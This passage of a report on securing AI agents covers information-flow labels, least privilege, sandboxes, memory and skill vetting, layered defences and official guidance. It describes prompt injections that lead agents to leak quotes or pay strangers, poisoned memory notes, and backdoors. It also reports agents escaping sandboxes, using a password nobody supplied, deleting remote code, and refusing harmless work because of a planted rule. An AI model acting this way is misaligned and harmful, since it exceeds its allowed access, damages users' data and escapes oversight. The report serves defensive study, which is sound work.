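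Information-flow control labels each piece of data an agent handles to show whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result.

This would have protected Brandt's €480 quote from its competitor. Suppose the office manager, the director and Brandt may read the note with the quote, while the office manager and the competitor may read the competitor's email. For a reply based on both,

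{manager, director, Brandt} ∩ {manager, competitor} = {manager}

The software would refuse to send the reply to the competitor, even though the email contained no hidden instruction. It would also stop the assistant from attaching the wrong file by accident.

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent that checks both labels before each consequential tool call. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Under these checks, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with the reasoning model o1. It completes more tasks because it keeps untrusted results out of the main model's context when it can, so they don't make later actions untrusted as well.

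The labels are harder to apply to a command line, because a single command can start other programs with unpredictable effects. Many coding agents instead run in a sandbox with fixed lists of the files and websites they may use, but the right lists depend on what the agent has read. Visiting a public website is usually harmless, but it can leak a confidential figure if the agent includes that figure in the address.

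*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors commands while they run. It holds back file changes until it has checked them, and checks each network request before sending it. It asks the user only when an action would break a policy. The comparison below is between Flowsh and the sandbox that let the agent complete the most tasks.

| Tasks | Reduction in approvals per completed task | Drop in task completion |
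|---|---|---|
| 17 office-style tasks | 5.8 times fewer | 7.9 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench | 22.5 times fewer | 9.7 percentage points |

In a separate test without approvals, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after an injection.

Some flow policies don't cover honest mistakes. The rule about trust blocks an action only if untrusted data may have influenced it, so the assistant could still delete a folder because it misunderstood the office manager. The rule about readers applies whatever the cause, including mistakes. Kim and colleagues also describe a looser combination in which data may go to an unauthorised reader as long as nothing untrusted influenced the decision. This lets a user share a confidential file on purpose, but it also lets the assistant send that file to the wrong person by mistake.

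### Limiting permissions

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access it needs for its current task. This limits harm whatever the cause. For example, the bank's software can reject a €5,000 payment whether the model misread an invoice or followed a stranger's instructions.

The protection a limit gives depends on exactly what it restricts. If the bank caps each payment at €1,000 but not the number of payments, the assistant can empty an account of €200,000 in 200 payments. A daily cap would prevent that. Neither cap stops a single payment of €950 to a stranger. Stopping that requires a list of permitted payees.

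The Frontier Model Forum discusses a rule that allows an agent at most two of the three capabilities Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a malicious email and send the firm's secrets to the person who wrote it. The office assistant has all three and needs them for some of its work. The rule is also aimed at data theft, so it doesn't necessarily stop a stranger who wants a payment, since that attack doesn't require the assistant to know any secrets.

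Some developers also narrow access by letting users grant it for one task only, or by letting an agent browse without being logged in to the user's accounts. A more ambitious idea is to grant each permission when a task needs it and withdraw it immediately afterwards. The Forum notes that this is awkward for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day.

Sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do, but only as long as the agent can't escape. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs before the Hugging Face break-in, so sandboxes have to get stronger as agents become more capable.

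### Controls on memory and skills

Text from an untrusted email can end up in a trusted note if the harness doesn't record where the text came from. Flowsh avoids this for files by storing the labels with them, so the old restrictions still apply when an agent reads the file in a later session. If the office assistant stored its notes this way, the false preference about copying invoices to a stranger would still count as untrusted three weeks later, and a flow check could block the email.

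Labels also have drawbacks. If the assistant combines ten notes into a summary and one came from a stranger, the whole summary becomes untrusted. Over the years, most of the memory could become untrusted, and the office manager would have to approve more and more actions. Labels also don't catch the assistant's own errors. If it swaps two digits while copying an account number from the director's list, the result is still labelled as trusted.

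Third-party skills need checking before installation. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found vulnerabilities in about 26 per cent of user-contributed skills. OpenClaw can check a plugin's digital signature, but users can turn off both this check and the sandbox. A signature proves only who published the plugin and that nobody has changed it since, so a signed plugin can still contain harmful instructions.

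According to the Forum, some developers direct users to lists of vetted tools and let them try other tools in a sandbox before giving those tools access to real data. Because connectors and tool descriptions change often, a developer would have to vet a tool again after each change or keep using the approved version.

### Which defence covers which threat

In the table, "reduces" means that the defence makes failures less likely without excluding them, and "limits" means that it reduces the possible damage.

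| Defence | Mistakes | Wrong goals and unsanctioned actions | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Poisoned notes | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Little effect |
| Input filters | No | No | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Little effect |
| Action checks | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| User confirmation | Reduces | Reduces | No | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
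| Separation | No | No | No | Protects the plan | Protects the plan if notes count as untrusted | Only if the trigger is in untrusted text |
| Flow checks | Can stop leaks | Can stop leaks | Can stop leaks | Stops forbidden flows | Stops forbidden flows if labels last | Can stop leaks |
| Least privilege and sandboxes | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Memory and skill controls | Little effect | No | No | Reduces, for skills | Reduces | No |

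Least privilege, sandboxes and action checks help against the threats in every column because they work regardless of why the agent acts. Backups do too, since they limit the harm from a deleted folder whatever the reason for the deletion. A firm that cannot tell which threats it faces would do well to start with these four defences.

No defence in the table is enough on its own. Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. Controls at different layers can also catch attacks that the others miss. If an input filter misses 20 per cent of injections and an action check independently misses 17 per cent of the resulting actions, only 3.4 per cent get past both. If the same wording can evade both, the figure could be as high as 17 per cent. Anthropic tries to keep its two checks independent by withholding tool results from the action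 classifier, so the text that misled the agent never reaches it.

### Defences that help one side and hurt the other

That choice makes another threat harder to detect. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the choice improves protection against injection.

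Stricter obedience also reduces some threats and increases others. An assistant that keeps closely to its instructions is less likely to use a password nobody gave it, which is what PocketOS's agent did, but more likely to forge an invoice when the office manager asks. If it still confuses data with instructions, it may also obey the stranger's email more reliably. Some developers therefore train models to follow the ranking of principals described earlier, but this works only to the extent that the model can tell who wrote each piece of text.

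More frequent refusals reduce harm from jailbreaks and some injections, but the assistant then leaves more of its ordinary work undone, such as paying an architecture practice's suppliers. An attacker can also cause refusals deliberately to disrupt that work. In one demonstration in *Taming OpenClaw*, a false rule in the agent's memory made it reject harmless requests in later sessions.

### Current practice and official guidance

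Developers now combine several of these defences. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 favours fixed limits outside the model's reasoning, supplemented by classifiers, and confirmation before irreversible steps. It recommends against relying on detection alone, and warns that confirmation can create an illusion of oversight if users click through it. The brief divides responsibility among developers, who work on the model's resistance, the businesses that deploy agents, which restrict access and keep logs, and users, who decide how much to permit.

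Anthropic has moved away from routinely asking users to confirm an agent's actions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, though the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It is concerned about harm from agents' own behaviour as well as from attackers. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with that model, documents overeager behaviour, and Anthropic's internal log includes a case where an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote copies of code.

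The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software risks. Prompt injection comes first in its list for applications built on language models (*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, 2026). OWASP added a separate list for agentic applications in December 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advise organisations to deny agents broad access, especially to sensitive data, and to use layered defences, strong identity management and continuous monitoring. Most of this advice also applies when there is no attacker.

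The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed the two kinds of threat together and separately. Its request for information on agent security covered injection, poisoning and backdoors, as well as harm from uncompromised models that game their specifications (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026, *Securing AI Agent Systems*). The request drew more than 80 substantive comments in March.

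NIST's newer documents divide the subject by cause. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a November draft, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes mitigations. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and invites comments on it until 18 December.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) covers incidents during training and evaluation in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, preserving evidence, shutting down the activity, and verifying containment before agents resume work.

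An organisation may not know at first whether an adversary is involved, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Most of the ten practices would make sense either way, so the organisation can start with them before it knows the cause.
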